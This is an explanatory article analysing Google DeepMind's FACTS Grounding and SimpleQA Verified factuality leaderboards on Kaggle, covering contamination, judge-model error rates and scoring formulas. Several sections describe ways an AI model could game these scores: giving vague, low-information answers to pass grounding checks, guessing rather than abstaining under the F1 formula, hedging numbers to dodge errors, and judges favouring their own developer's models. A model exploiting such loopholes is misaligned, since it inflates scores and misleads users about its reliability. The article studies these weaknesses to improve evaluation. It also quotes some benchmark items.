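# FACTS Grounding and SimpleQA Verified: Google DeepMind's factuality leaderboards on Kaggle

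## What do the two leaderboards test, and how does Kaggle run them?

FACTS Grounding and SimpleQA Verified are public tests of factuality in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Factuality means how accurate a model's statements are, or how well they are supported by a source the user told the model to use. Researchers at Google wrote both tests, and Kaggle, a Google-owned website best known for machine-learning competitions, hosts the results.

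Both tests are benchmarks, which score every model on the same prompts by the same rule. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks the models by score. On both tests, a judge model grades the answers instead of a person. The judge is a language model with a prompt that explains how to grade another model's answer. Adding a new model to the table therefore takes little human work, but every score depends on how well the judge grades.

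### Two kinds of factuality

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang et al., 2024) divides research on factuality into two scenarios. In the first, the model must stay within a supplied text, and in the second, it must get facts about the world right without one. FACTS Grounding tests only the first, while SimpleQA Verified tests only recall from memory.

A FACTS Grounding prompt has three parts: a standing instruction, a document and a request. In one published example, the instruction tells the model to answer only from the document. The document, about 1,100 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, describes a robot that cleans skyscraper windows. The user asks how such robots work and what they mean for the people who now do the job. An answer is grounded if the document supports every factual claim in it. Even a single true claim about window cleaners' wages would fail the whole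 answer if the document did not mention wages.

The SimpleQA Verified leaderboard gives the model only a question. One example from *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is "From which university did David Hibbett receive his Bachelor of Arts degree?" The correct answer is the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The model may not search the web, so it has to rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its trained weights alone. The ban on search is essential because models scored almost perfectly when Haas and colleagues let them use tools, so the test could no longer distinguish between them.

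A grounded answer can still be false, because the document may be wrong, and Jacovi and colleagues want the model to follow the document even where it conflicts with what the model learned elsewhere. A model that is good at grounding its answers in a document may also be poor at recalling facts from memory, and the reverse. When Google later ran a grounding test and a memory test on the same models, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 69.9% on grounding and 30.7% on memory, while OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% on grounding and 57.1% on memory.

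Outside contractors wrote the FACTS Grounding prompts, and the Google team checked all of them by hand. The documents come from medicine (29%), law, internet and technology, finance and retail. Most requests ask the model to find facts, or to find and summarise them. The team excluded anything that required creativity, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning, so that a failure would more likely reflect poor grounding than weak reasoning. The documents average 2,500 tokens, and the longest are 32,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words.

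### From SimpleQA to the FACTS suite

OpenAI released the original SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions about obscure facts, in late 2024. It quickly became an industry standard, according to Haas and colleagues. Google released FACTS Grounding on 17 December 2024, with a Kaggle leaderboard of nine models. SimpleQA Verified followed on 9 September 2025. Haas and colleagues had found wrong answers, near-duplicate questions and lopsided topics in OpenAI's set, so they corrected it and cut it to 1,000 questions.

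On 9 December 2025, Google launched the FACTS suite, which combines its grounding test with three others. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite in full. FACTS Grounding v2 checks long answers against a document, and FACTS Parametric consists of short questions that the model must answer from memory. In FACTS Search the model has a web search tool, and in FACTS Multimodal it answers questions about images. The FACTS Score is the average accuracy over the four tests.

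The launch announcement, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), mentions SimpleQA Verified as a separate benchmark, not one of the suite's four. FACTS Parametric also tests recall, but it has its own 2,104 questions, which Google drew from topics of wide user interest and checked against Wikipedia.

Grounding v2 has replaced the original FACTS Grounding, according to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, a list of the company's benchmarks. Although the announcement called v2 "extended", Cheng and colleagues state that it uses the same set of prompts as the original, with different judge models and a revised grading prompt. Because the grading changed, scores from the 2024 table and the v2 table are not directly comparable.

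### Who does what

When FACTS Grounding launched in 2024, its research team ran the reported experiments. For the suite, Google moved that work to Kaggle, which owns the private prompts, tests the leading models and hosts the results, according to Google DeepMind's announcement. Kaggle has a smaller role in SimpleQA Verified. Haas and colleagues ran the first evaluations and thank Kaggle for hosting the dataset and leaderboard.

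Kaggle is a wholly owned subsidiary of Google, as its own staff acknowledge in the position paper *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025). Several Kaggle employees also co-wrote the FACTS Grounding paper. Google wrote the tests, owns the company that keeps the private prompts, and enters its own Gemini models. This isn't evidence of unfair treatment, but rival developers have to trust that Kaggle operates separately from the Gemini teams.

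The process for getting an outside developer's model onto either leaderboard is not clearly documented. Google DeepMind's launch post, *FACTS Grounding* (2024), invited developers to test their models on the public prompts or submit them for evaluation, and Cheng and colleagues promise that the suite will stay open to new submissions. Neither document gives a procedure, acceptance criteria or a timetable, though the 2024 paper lists a contact e-mail address. For SimpleQA Verified, anyone can download the questions and grading code and compute a score themselves, but the paper doesn't explain how to get a model onto the official leaderboard.

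Since January 2026, Kaggle has let anyone write a benchmark and run it on models from Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and others (Aaron and Risdal, 2026, *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle*). This helps people who have a test and need models to run it on, but not developers whose models are missing from the FACTS leaderboard.

### Public and private splits

Google published about half of the FACTS Grounding prompts (the public split) and withheld the rest (the private split). The 2024 paper calls these splits Open and Blind. Google divided the other parts of the suite the same way, but not SimpleQA Verified.

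| Test | Public prompts | Private prompts |
|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (original and v2) | 860 | 859 |
| FACTS Parametric | 1,052 | 1,052 |
| FACTS Search | 890 | 994 |
| FACTS Multimodal | 711 | 811 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 1,000 | none described |

A private split is meant to guard against contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. Contamination can raise a model's score without improving the ability being tested. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous quantities of web text, which can include published benchmarks.

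Contamination is a serious risk for a memory test like SimpleQA Verified, because the published file contains the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that ran all 1,000 questions itself, warns on its *SimpleQA Verified* page that Qwen3-Max-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is probably contaminated on them. This is hard to confirm or rule out because the test has no private questions to compare with the public ones. FACTS Parametric withholds half of its questions, which makes contamination easier to check.

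The private half of FACTS Grounding only partly protects the headline score, which averages both halves. If training on the public prompts raised a model's accuracy on them by ten points and didn't change its accuracy on the private half, the headline score would still rise by five.

Sculley and colleagues suggest comparing a model's public and private scores to detect possible training on the test. The idea is sound, but the launch results show that a gap can have other causes. Averaged over the three judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 77.5% on the public half and 70.9% on the private half, a gap of almost seven points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a gap of five points, and the other seven models had gaps of about two points or less. Google had only just published the public prompts, so training on them cannot explain the Claude gaps. With some 860 prompts in each half, chance could produce a difference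 of up to about four points, so Haiku's gap is probably not due to chance. Jacovi and colleagues do not explain it. If a later model shows a similar gap, it would help to check whether its predecessors had one too. The suite paper by Cheng and colleagues cannot be used for this check because it reports only the two halves combined.

### What a private split cannot protect

The private prompts are kept off the web, but the companies under test still receive them. The leading commercial models run on their developers' own servers, so Kaggle must send each private prompt there to get an answer. The judge models also need the document and the request to grade an answer, and the original judges came from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a test of a Google model therefore sent the private prompts to two of Google's competitors.

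Many providers let customers turn off prompt logging, but Sculley and colleagues point out that this still requires trusting the provider not to change its policy and every researcher who handles the data to follow it without error. They suggest a stricter rule of thumb, which is to treat a test as leaked once anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. By that standard, which comes from Kaggle's own staff, the private half of FACTS Grounding leaked when the first outside model answered it, and Grounding v2 reused the same prompts a year later.

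The rule is probably too strict for this test. FACTS Grounding prompts have no answer key, so a company that kept them would have to produce good answers before it could train on them. A company could still do this, and if both the public and private halves had leaked, comparing their scores would not reveal it.

Kaggle has a cleaner solution in its competitions, where entrants hand over their models and Kaggle runs them on an isolated machine with no network access. But companies that sell access to a closed model are unlikely to hand it over. Google DeepMind has since begun to look for a way around this. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in benchmarks of proprietary models.

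### The authors' case on contamination

Another weakness is that the FACTS Grounding documents, including those in the private half, come from the open web, so many models have probably been trained on them. No public/private split can fix this. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give three reasons why the benchmark is still useful.

"The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard" argues that the requests and instructions are new even where the documents are not, and that answering new questions about familiar documents is an important use of language models. This was a good argument in December 2024, but it stopped applying to the public half on the day of release, when the requests went online with the documents. It holds for the private half as long as the companies that receive the prompts do not train on them.

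The FACTS Grounding paper also argues that pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict web text, does not optimise the skill under test, so a model that has seen a document won't necessarily be able to stay within it. I think this is right, but familiarity with the document might still help.

A judge checks whether a claim appears in the document, and cannot tell whether the model read it there or remembered it. Familiarity might also hurt, by leading the model to add true details from other pages on the same subject. Jacovi and colleagues report no experiment showing which effect is larger. They also note that fine-tuning after pre-training can steer a model towards factuality. A developer could aim that fine-tuning at this kind of prompt.

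The remaining argument is that no leading model has an edge, because all of them were trained on large collections of web data. At best this defends the ranking, since an advantage that every model shares would still inflate every score. It also assumes that the collections are similar, which there is some reason to doubt. Web publishers can bar particular companies from using their pages, and Haas and colleagues dropped 809 candidate questions because the source pages belonged to publishers who had adopted such controls. The argument is even weaker when the models were trained at different times, because the public prompts may be in the training data of a model trained in 2026 but were not on the web before December 2024.

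Google has more recently leaned towards keeping prompts private. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) released a benchmark of 544 easy questions on 24 November 2026, also with a Kaggle leaderboard, but published only about 20% of the prompts. They wrote new seed prompts instead of building on material already online. Outsiders can inspect only roughly 110 prompts, compared with 860 for FACTS Grounding, but a model that memorised everything public would gain much less. The team still had to send the withheld prompts to the 18 models it tested.

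## How does FACTS Grounding decide whether a long answer is grounded?

FACTS Grounding has no answer key, so the judge models compare each long answer with the document. Google's own tests found that these judges make a lot of mistakes.

### The prompts

Some prompts supply a set of reviews instead of a single document. Law (22%) is the largest field other than medicine, and retail (11%) is the smallest. Fact-finding, with or without a summary, makes up about 61% of requests, and the rest include requests for definitions, comparisons, and pros and cons. Jacovi and colleagues told the writers to avoid questions about a text's tone or its author's intentions. This makes grading easier, because checking whether a report contains a figure is simpler than checking whether its author was being ironic.

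The standing instruction sometimes includes rules besides staying within the document. In one published example, the user asks which famous economists are mentioned in a text on economic systems. The instruction requires a section with a heading for each part of the answer, and an explanation in exactly three bullet points. If the text mentions an economist only in passing, it may not contain enough for three bullet points, and a model that adds material from memory to complete them fails.

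### From answer to score

Each judge receives the user's request, the document and the answer. The prompt for two of the judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, tells them to split the answer into sentences and give each sentence one of four labels:

- supported, with an excerpt from the document that fully backs the sentence
- contradictory, with an excerpt that conflicts with it
- unsupported
- not in need of support, such as a greeting or an opinion

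In the prompt's example, the only facts in the document are that apples are red and bananas are yellow, so "Bananas are green" is contradictory and "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported. The judge may use outside knowledge only when it is trivial. The third judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gets a simpler prompt and labels each sentence accurate or inaccurate. All three judges fail the whole answer if it has one bad sentence.

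Each judge scores a model by the percentage of the model's answers that the judge passes, and the model's overall score is the average of the three judges' scores. An answer that only two judges pass therefore counts two thirds as much as one that all three pass.

This all-or-nothing rule makes long answers more likely to fail. If each sentence independently had a 99% chance of being supported, a ten-sentence answer would pass 90% of the time and a thirty-sentence answer only 74%. A model could raise its score by including very little information. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy from a research report. A reply that wind energy is renewable and clean but has "some challenges too" is grounded but almost useless.

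The eligibility filter is meant to catch answers like this. Using a separate prompt, the same three models judge how well the answer follows the user's request, with a baseline answer for comparison. An answer is ineligible only if all three find major issues with it, and ineligible answers count as wrong. Jacovi and colleagues chose this unanimous rule to remove the worst answers while keeping the benchmark focused on grounding. Google DeepMind's launch post puts the filter before the grounding check, but the order doesn't affect the score.

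### How often the judges are wrong

To choose the grounding prompts, the Google team tried seven templates with each judge on about 400 human-labelled answers. The printed error rates imply that 344 of these answers were grounded and 62 were ungrounded. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a judge that called every answer grounded would be right 85% of the time. The Claude and GPT-4o judges were right less often than this, even with their chosen prompts.

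The team used macro-F1 instead. An F1 score combines the share of a class's members that the judge finds with how often the judge is right when it assigns that class. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers, so a judge that labeled every answer grounded would get about 46. With its best template, each judge scored about 70.

| Judge | Macro-F1 | Ungrounded answers passed | Grounded answers rejected | Score for a model that is grounded 80% of the time |
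|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.5 | 56% | 5% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2 | 45% | 11% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 69.7 | 32% | 17% | 73% |

The Gemini judge's false positive rate, the share of ungrounded answers it passed, was more than half. GPT-4o was stricter, but of the 101 answers it failed, people had labelled 59 as grounded.

Even these figures may be slightly too favorable, because the team reported results on the same answers it had used to choose the templates. With only 62 ungrounded answers, each false positive rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way. The dataset card, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding 1.0 Public Examples*, calls the judges "potentially noisy" and includes the judging prompts, so outsiders can test them.

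An outside test in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as a judge, with a lightly adapted version of the FACTS prompt, on four sets of summaries with human labels. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy, the mean of its success rates on grounded and ungrounded answers, averaged 76.6%, close to the 75.3% that Google's own error rates imply. It was only 65.9% on FaithBench, whose articles were chosen because earlier detectors disagreed about their summaries.

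Tamber and colleagues raised the FaithBench figure to 79.5% by showing GPT-4o nine other human-labeled summaries of the same article. Google could try the same method on FACTS Grounding, but people would first have to label several answers to each of the 1,719 prompts.

### What the errors do to a score

The last column of the table comes from a standard formula for imperfect tests, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to judge models. Let p be the share of a model's answers that are truly grounded, FPR the false positive rate, and FNR the false negative rate, meaning the share of grounded answers that the judge rejects. Leaving the eligibility filter aside:

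observed score = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

If 80% of a model's answers are grounded, the Gemini judge would give it a score of about 87%, because the judge passes 94.8% of grounded answers and 56.5% of ungrounded ones (0.80 × 0.948 + 0.20 × 0.565 ≈ 0.87). The launch results show a similar spread between judges. Before the filter, the Gemini judge passed about 87% of GPT-4o's answers, the Claude judge about 78%, and the GPT-4o judge about 74%.

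The three scores in the table average almost exactly 80% only because the judges' two kinds of error happen to cancel out near that level. A model that was grounded 60% of the time would average about 71%, and one grounded 90% of the time would average about 84%.

The judges' errors shrink the gaps between models. On average, the judges pass 89% of grounded answers and 45% of ungrounded ones, a difference of 44 percentage points, so a true ten-point gap between two models becomes about 4.4 points on the leaderboard. This wouldn't change the order of the models by itself, but it makes real differences harder to tell from chance.

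Lee and colleagues show how to invert the formula to estimate the true rate. For FACTS Grounding, the estimate would be rough because there are so few human labels. If a model's answers were grounded 80% of the time, an estimate using only the GPT-4o judge would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. The published margins for individual judges are about two to three points, but they do not account for the judges' mistakes.

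All of this assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every model, which may well be false. A judge is more likely to notice a plain contradiction than a plausible detail that the document doesn't mention. If one model tends to contradict the document and another tends to add such details, the second model will get too much credit.

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges separated right from wrong answers to a set of biology questions much better for one model than for another. A correction that assumed the judges had equal error rates on both models ranked the wrong one higher with high confidence.

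### What the eligibility filter misses

The filter is weaker than the grounding check. In a test on 450 answers with human labels, Claude missed 63% of the ineligible answers, Gemini 74% and GPT-4o 81%. This reading is an inference, because Jacovi and colleagues do not say which class their error rates treat as positive. If the figures described eligible answers, the judges would have rejected most good answers, and the filter would probably have lowered scores by far more than the 0.4 to 2.9 points it took off each model's average at launch.

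The filter rejects an answer only if all three judges do, so it can't catch more ineligible answers than the most lenient judge. GPT-4o caught 29 of the 150 ineligible answers, so the filter catches at most 19%, and only if the other two judges reject the same 29. If the judges' verdicts were unrelated, it would catch about 2%. Requiring unanimity does protect good answers, since GPT-4o alone rejected only 5% of the eligible ones. I think the rule is defensible given the benchmark's aim, but it leaves plenty of room for a model to gain by being vague.

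Another problem is that the filter's prompt leaves out the document. The team tested the prompt with and without it and chose the version without, which had the higher macro-F1 for all three judges. A judge given only the request and the answer can recognise the wind-energy answer as vague, but it can't detect that an answer with two specific advantages has left out five others. The prompt also appears to omit the formatting rules in the standing instruction, such as the demand for three bullet points.

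The grounding check doesn't make up for this, because it checks only the sentences in the answer, not what the answer leaves out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, measured the effect on answers that left out half of a reference text. When GPT-4.1 listed the claims in the answer and checked each one, it recognised only 16% of these answers as incomplete. When it listed the claims in the reference and looked for each one in the answer, it recognised 87%.

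Zhang used short references and cut the answers mechanically, so the results may not carry over to long documents. Still, listing the required content first seems a better way to find omissions. Google already does this in FACTS Multimodal, where people list the facts an answer must include.

### Do judges favour their own answers?

All the models on the launch leaderboard came from the three companies whose models served as judges. Jacovi and colleagues found that the judges rated their own answers an average of 3.23% higher than those of other models. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that such comparisons don't separate bias from quality, because a judge may also write better answers.

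Comparing how different judges grade the same answers is a fairer test of self-preference, because differences in answer quality cancel out. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) does this with medical answers. In FACTS Grounding, averaged over the two halves of the test, the Claude judge put Claude 3.5 Sonnet 6.7 points ahead of GPT-4o before the filter. The Gemini judge put it only one point ahead, and the GPT-4o judge put GPT-4o ahead by about half a point. This fits self-preference, though the Claude and GPT-4o judges might just have different standards for what counts as support.

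*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most judges gave related models too much credit, even on yes-or-no criteria. The bias was especially strong for GPT-5 on a coding test.

Checking an answer against a source depends less on taste, so the bias might be smaller in this task. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, tested this by changing one fact in the source passages for each of 275 questions. For example, they changed a 48% rise in basketball attendance to 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages, and the same three models then judged the answers against the originals. They caught 78–91% of the answers that repeated a planted error, and were about as good at catching their own model's errors as the other models' errors.

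The same study found that, among answers that avoided the planted error, judges flagged their own model's answers 4.3 points less often than the other judges did. Selvam and Ghosh do not count this as leniency, because such answers could contain other errors, and a human review of 25 flagged cases found no clear false alarms. But if the flags were mostly correct, a judge that flags its own model less often than others do is probably missing real errors.

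Google uses several judges from different companies to counter self-preference. With three judges, a bias of 3.23 points in one of them adds about 1.1 points to the average. This was reasonably fair at launch because each of the three companies had a judge, but a model from any other developer would not get this increase.

### What changed in v2

Grounding v2 replaces the original three judges with two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Cheng and colleagues chose these judges and a slightly revised judging prompt after tests on a new set of 320 human-labelled answers. The judges' macro-F1 scores were 65.3 and 65.2. These are lower than the 2024 figures of about 70, but the scores can't be compared directly because the answers were different.

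The paper does not report false positive rates for v2, but they can be calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall, which imply 252 grounded and 68 ungrounded answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 83.33%, so it passed 210 of the grounded answers. Its precision of 85.71% means it passed 245 answers in total, 35 of them ungrounded. Its false positive rate was therefore 35/68, or about 51%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 22/68, or about 32%.

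The new judges and prompt are an improvement, even though these rates are close to those of the original judges in 2024. When Cheng and colleagues ran the original judges with the old prompt on the new answers, those judges passed 71–85% of the ungrounded ones. By the same formula as before, a true ten-point gap between models would shrink to about 1.3 points with the old judges and about 3.6 points with the new ones, so a large part of any difference still disappears.

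The comparison also casts doubt on the assumption that error rates are constant. GPT-4o's false positive rate was 32% on the 2024 answers and 71% on the 2025 ones, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Cheng and colleagues do not explain the increase. The newer answers may contain subtler errors, or the people who labelled them may have been stricter. Either way, error rates measured on one set of answers may not apply to answers from the next generation of models.

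The new judges also reject more grounded answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17% of them and GPT-5 rejected 27%. A model whose answers are grounded 80% of the time would score about 71% on average with the new judges, compared with 80% under the original judges' 2024 error rates. A lower score under v2 therefore doesn't mean a model has become worse.

Self-preference matters more with only two judges. A bias of 3.23 points in one judge would now add 1.6 points to the average, and only Google and OpenAI models could benefit. Anthropic no longer has a judge because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did poorly on the new set, with a macro-F1 of 53. But that model dates from October 2024, and the comparison included 2025 models from Google and OpenAI but no newer Claude. The two new judges also run the eligibility filter. Cheng and colleagues report no new estimate of self-preference and no new test of how many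 ineligible answers the judges catch.

Newer judges might do better. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast as judges of single claims from AI search answers. On a sample of 101 claims, the three judges agreed with a human annotator 90–95% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash missed none of the 46 claims that the annotator marked as unsupported, and GPT-5.2 missed one. Single claims are an easier test than FACTS Grounding, where misjudging one sentence can change the verdict on the whole answer. Two human annotators who labelled the same 49 claims disagreed on about 12% of them.

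## How was SimpleQA Verified made, and what does its score reward?

SimpleQA Verified has an answer key, unlike FACTS Grounding, so the judge model only has to compare a short answer with the correct one. That makes grading fairly reliable. The choice of questions and the formula that turns grades into a score are more open to dispute.

### The faults in SimpleQA

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe how OpenAI built the original SimpleQA. A human annotator wrote a question with a single short answer and linked to a page that supported it. A second annotator then answered the question independently, and OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched. To make the test hard, the first annotator also looked at answers from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least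 one answer was wrong.

As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the questions. Wei and colleagues estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the questions were faulty. One question had two correct answers because John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

Haas and colleagues found larger problems. Many questions were near-duplicates, including 119 about when Colombian municipalities were founded. They suspect the annotators' incentives were the cause, since reusing a template is quicker than finding a new subject. The set was also unbalanced. A third of the answers were dates and a quarter were people's names, so a model that was bad at dates would get a score that understated its general knowledge. Science and technology was the largest topic, at about 20% of the questions.

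### From 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues cut the set in stages and measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1-score after each one. The SimpleQA F1-score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro F1-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Only one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
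| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' crawling preferences | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
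| Keep the hardest | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The team removed duplicates in two rounds, with a different method in each, because each method misses some. The first round used embeddings, which represent a question's meaning as a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings have similar numbers. The second used TF-IDF, which compares the words that two questions share and gives more weight to rare ones. The second round caught eight questions about the codes of regional transport offices in India and seven about episodes of *South Park*.

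The publishers' step was unrelated to question quality. Balancing then reduced the share of dates from 33% to 22% and of science and technology from 20% to 16%, according to Epoch AI's figures for the finished test.

Haas and colleagues looked for wrong or disputed answers by comparing the answer key with the original source pages and with answers from models that could search the web. They corrected some entries and removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, about 12%. That share is four times the error rate OpenAI estimated, but the two aren't directly comparable because sources can conflict even when the answer key is right.

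The selection may also have raised the figure. In the earlier steps, the team preferred questions that several models got wrong, but a correct answer is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. Selecting for difficulty before checking the answers therefore tends to collect questions with incorrect keys. Haas and colleagues checked the answers afterwards, so most of these questions should be gone.

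Cleaning made the test easier, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4. Accepting a range of numeric answers, which changed the grading but not the questions, accounted for 1.9 points of the increase. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 easy questions to leave more room for improvement, and the score fell to 55.6. If Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted about 99% of the questions both before and after the cut, it must have answered about 70 of those 73 correctly. The final score is close to the original 55.1 only because the effects of cleaning the test and selecting harder questions roughly cancelled out.

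### Does the difficulty filter favour some models?

Haas and colleagues used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to measure difficulty. When they chose between questions with the same source page, removed near-duplicates and balanced the topics, they preferred to keep questions that all three models had answered incorrectly. In the final step, they dropped questions that all the leading models had answered correctly.

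This penalises the three models used as filters. Choosing questions that GPT-4o got wrong will lower its score, even if it knows as much as a model that wasn't used as a filter. Later models from the same developer may also score lower, because they probably share much of the earlier model's training data and therefore some of its gaps in knowledge.

The results partly support this. GPT-4o's score fell by 3.5 points from the original SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4's by 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4's by 4.4. All three drops were statistically significant. The other ten models' scores rose by an average of about 0.8 points. The selection also changed the order of some models. Claude Opus 4 was 0.4 points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on the original test and 5.0 points behind it on SimpleQA Verified.

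There is little sign that the filter helped Google. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by only 0.5 points, and its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.6 points to 3.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more closely related to the Gemini model used as the filter, fell by 1.4 points, but the drop was not statistically significant.

Another explanation, which fits the results at least as well, is that the filter may have selected facts that are hard to recall without first writing out a chain of reasoning. That would put models that answer directly at a disadvantage, whoever made them. At standard settings, the three filter models answer directly. So do GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and all five scored lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original. Of the eight models that reason first, seven scored higher, including OpenAI's o3, o4-mini and GPT-5.

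Neither explanation is certain, because the comparison combines the effects of every change to the test, including the balancing and the new numeric ranges. Outsiders could separate these effects by running the models on a random sample of the cleaned questions.

For FACTS Parametric, Cheng and colleagues instead chose the less common topics among those that interest many users. Some of the questions read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown". Gemini 2.5 Pro used a search tool to propose an answer to each question, and the team kept only answers that Wikipedia supported.

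The team then gave the questions to five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and kept only those that all five got wrong. Three human annotators checked each remaining question and answer. None of the 15 models in the published results was open-weight, so the filter did not directly penalise any of them, but it could penalise an open-weight model added later if a related model was among the five.

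This is a fairer way to select hard questions, but Google's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still proposes the answers and grades the models. Cheng and colleagues also tested a mixed panel of judges that included o3 and Grok 4, which ranked the models in the same order.

### How GPT-4.1 grades the answers

For SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4.1 receives the question, the correct answer and the model's answer, and grades the model's answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The model's answer is correct if it contains the required information and does not contradict the correct answer. Extra details do not affect the grade. "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

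OpenAI's original version of this method worked well. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers and disagreed with the judge on only two. To find the remaining problems, Haas and colleagues used the original judging prompt to grade each answer ten times, at a setting that made the grades more random. They then reviewed the answers whose grades varied most. Approximate numbers and vague refusals caused many of the problems.

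SimpleQA Verified fixed the numeric problem by adding a range to the answer key. For example, one question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the correct answer is 8,282. The judge now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so an answer of 8,333, which was wrong under the old rule, counts as correct. The range is usually about 1% either way for numbers between 51 and 10,000, and about 5% for larger ones. Counts of up to 50 must be exact.

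Some of these ranges are generous. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578, but any figure from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 is accepted. A model could get this question right by remembering that the castle gets about 2.1 million visitors a year. The ranges changed the grades of about 20 Gemini 2.5 Pro answers from wrong to right.

The prompt also has rules for hedging. A model may mention several possible answers, but the judge grades only the one it commits to. If the model lists candidates without choosing, the answer counts as not attempted, so it can't get credit by listing every plausible name. If it commits to a wrong answer, the answer still counts as wrong even if the model expresses doubt.

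The prompt has a small loophole for numbers. If the correct answer is 120,000, it treats "100k" as incorrect but "around 100k" as not attempted. A model can therefore avoid an error by being vague, and the scoring formula penalizes a non-attempt less than an error.

### Why guessing usually raises the score

Let c be the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and a the share that it attempts. Its accuracy on attempted questions is then c/a. The F1-score is the harmonic mean of c and c/a:

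F1 = 2 / (1/c + a/c) = 2c / (1 + a)

Suppose a model is about to decline one of N questions, but could guess and be right with probability p. The guess would raise a by 1/N and raise c by p/N on average. The expected score would go up if:

2(c + p/N) / (1 + a + 1/N) > 2c / (1 + a)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves p(1 + a) > c, or p > c/(1 + a), where c/(1 + a) is half the F1-score. So a guess raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than F1/2.

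Wei and colleagues warned about this loophole in 2024, noting that a model scoring below 50% should always guess if it is at least 50% sure of its answer. The incentive is much stronger than this suggests, because the confidence above which such a model should guess is always below 25%.

The table applies the formula to three models from the first evaluation. The last column shows the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, which is what each model would score if it lost one point for each wrong answer.

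| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F1-score | Guessing pays above | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 | 28% | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 | 17% | −28.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 | 14% | +2.9 |

Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and answered 19.2% of the full set correctly. Its F1-score was therefore 2 × 0.192 / 1.355, or 28.3%, and any guess with more than about a 14% chance of being right would have raised its expected score. If it had guessed on all 645 questions it declined and been right on a quarter of them, its score would have risen to about 35.3%, just above GPT-4o's, but it would also have given about 480 more wrong answers.

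GPT-4o could gain almost nothing this way because it already attempted 97% of the questions. It was wrong almost four times as often as Claude Opus 4, yet it scored 6.6 points higher. For a user who can't easily check the answers, Claude Opus 4 might well be the better choice.

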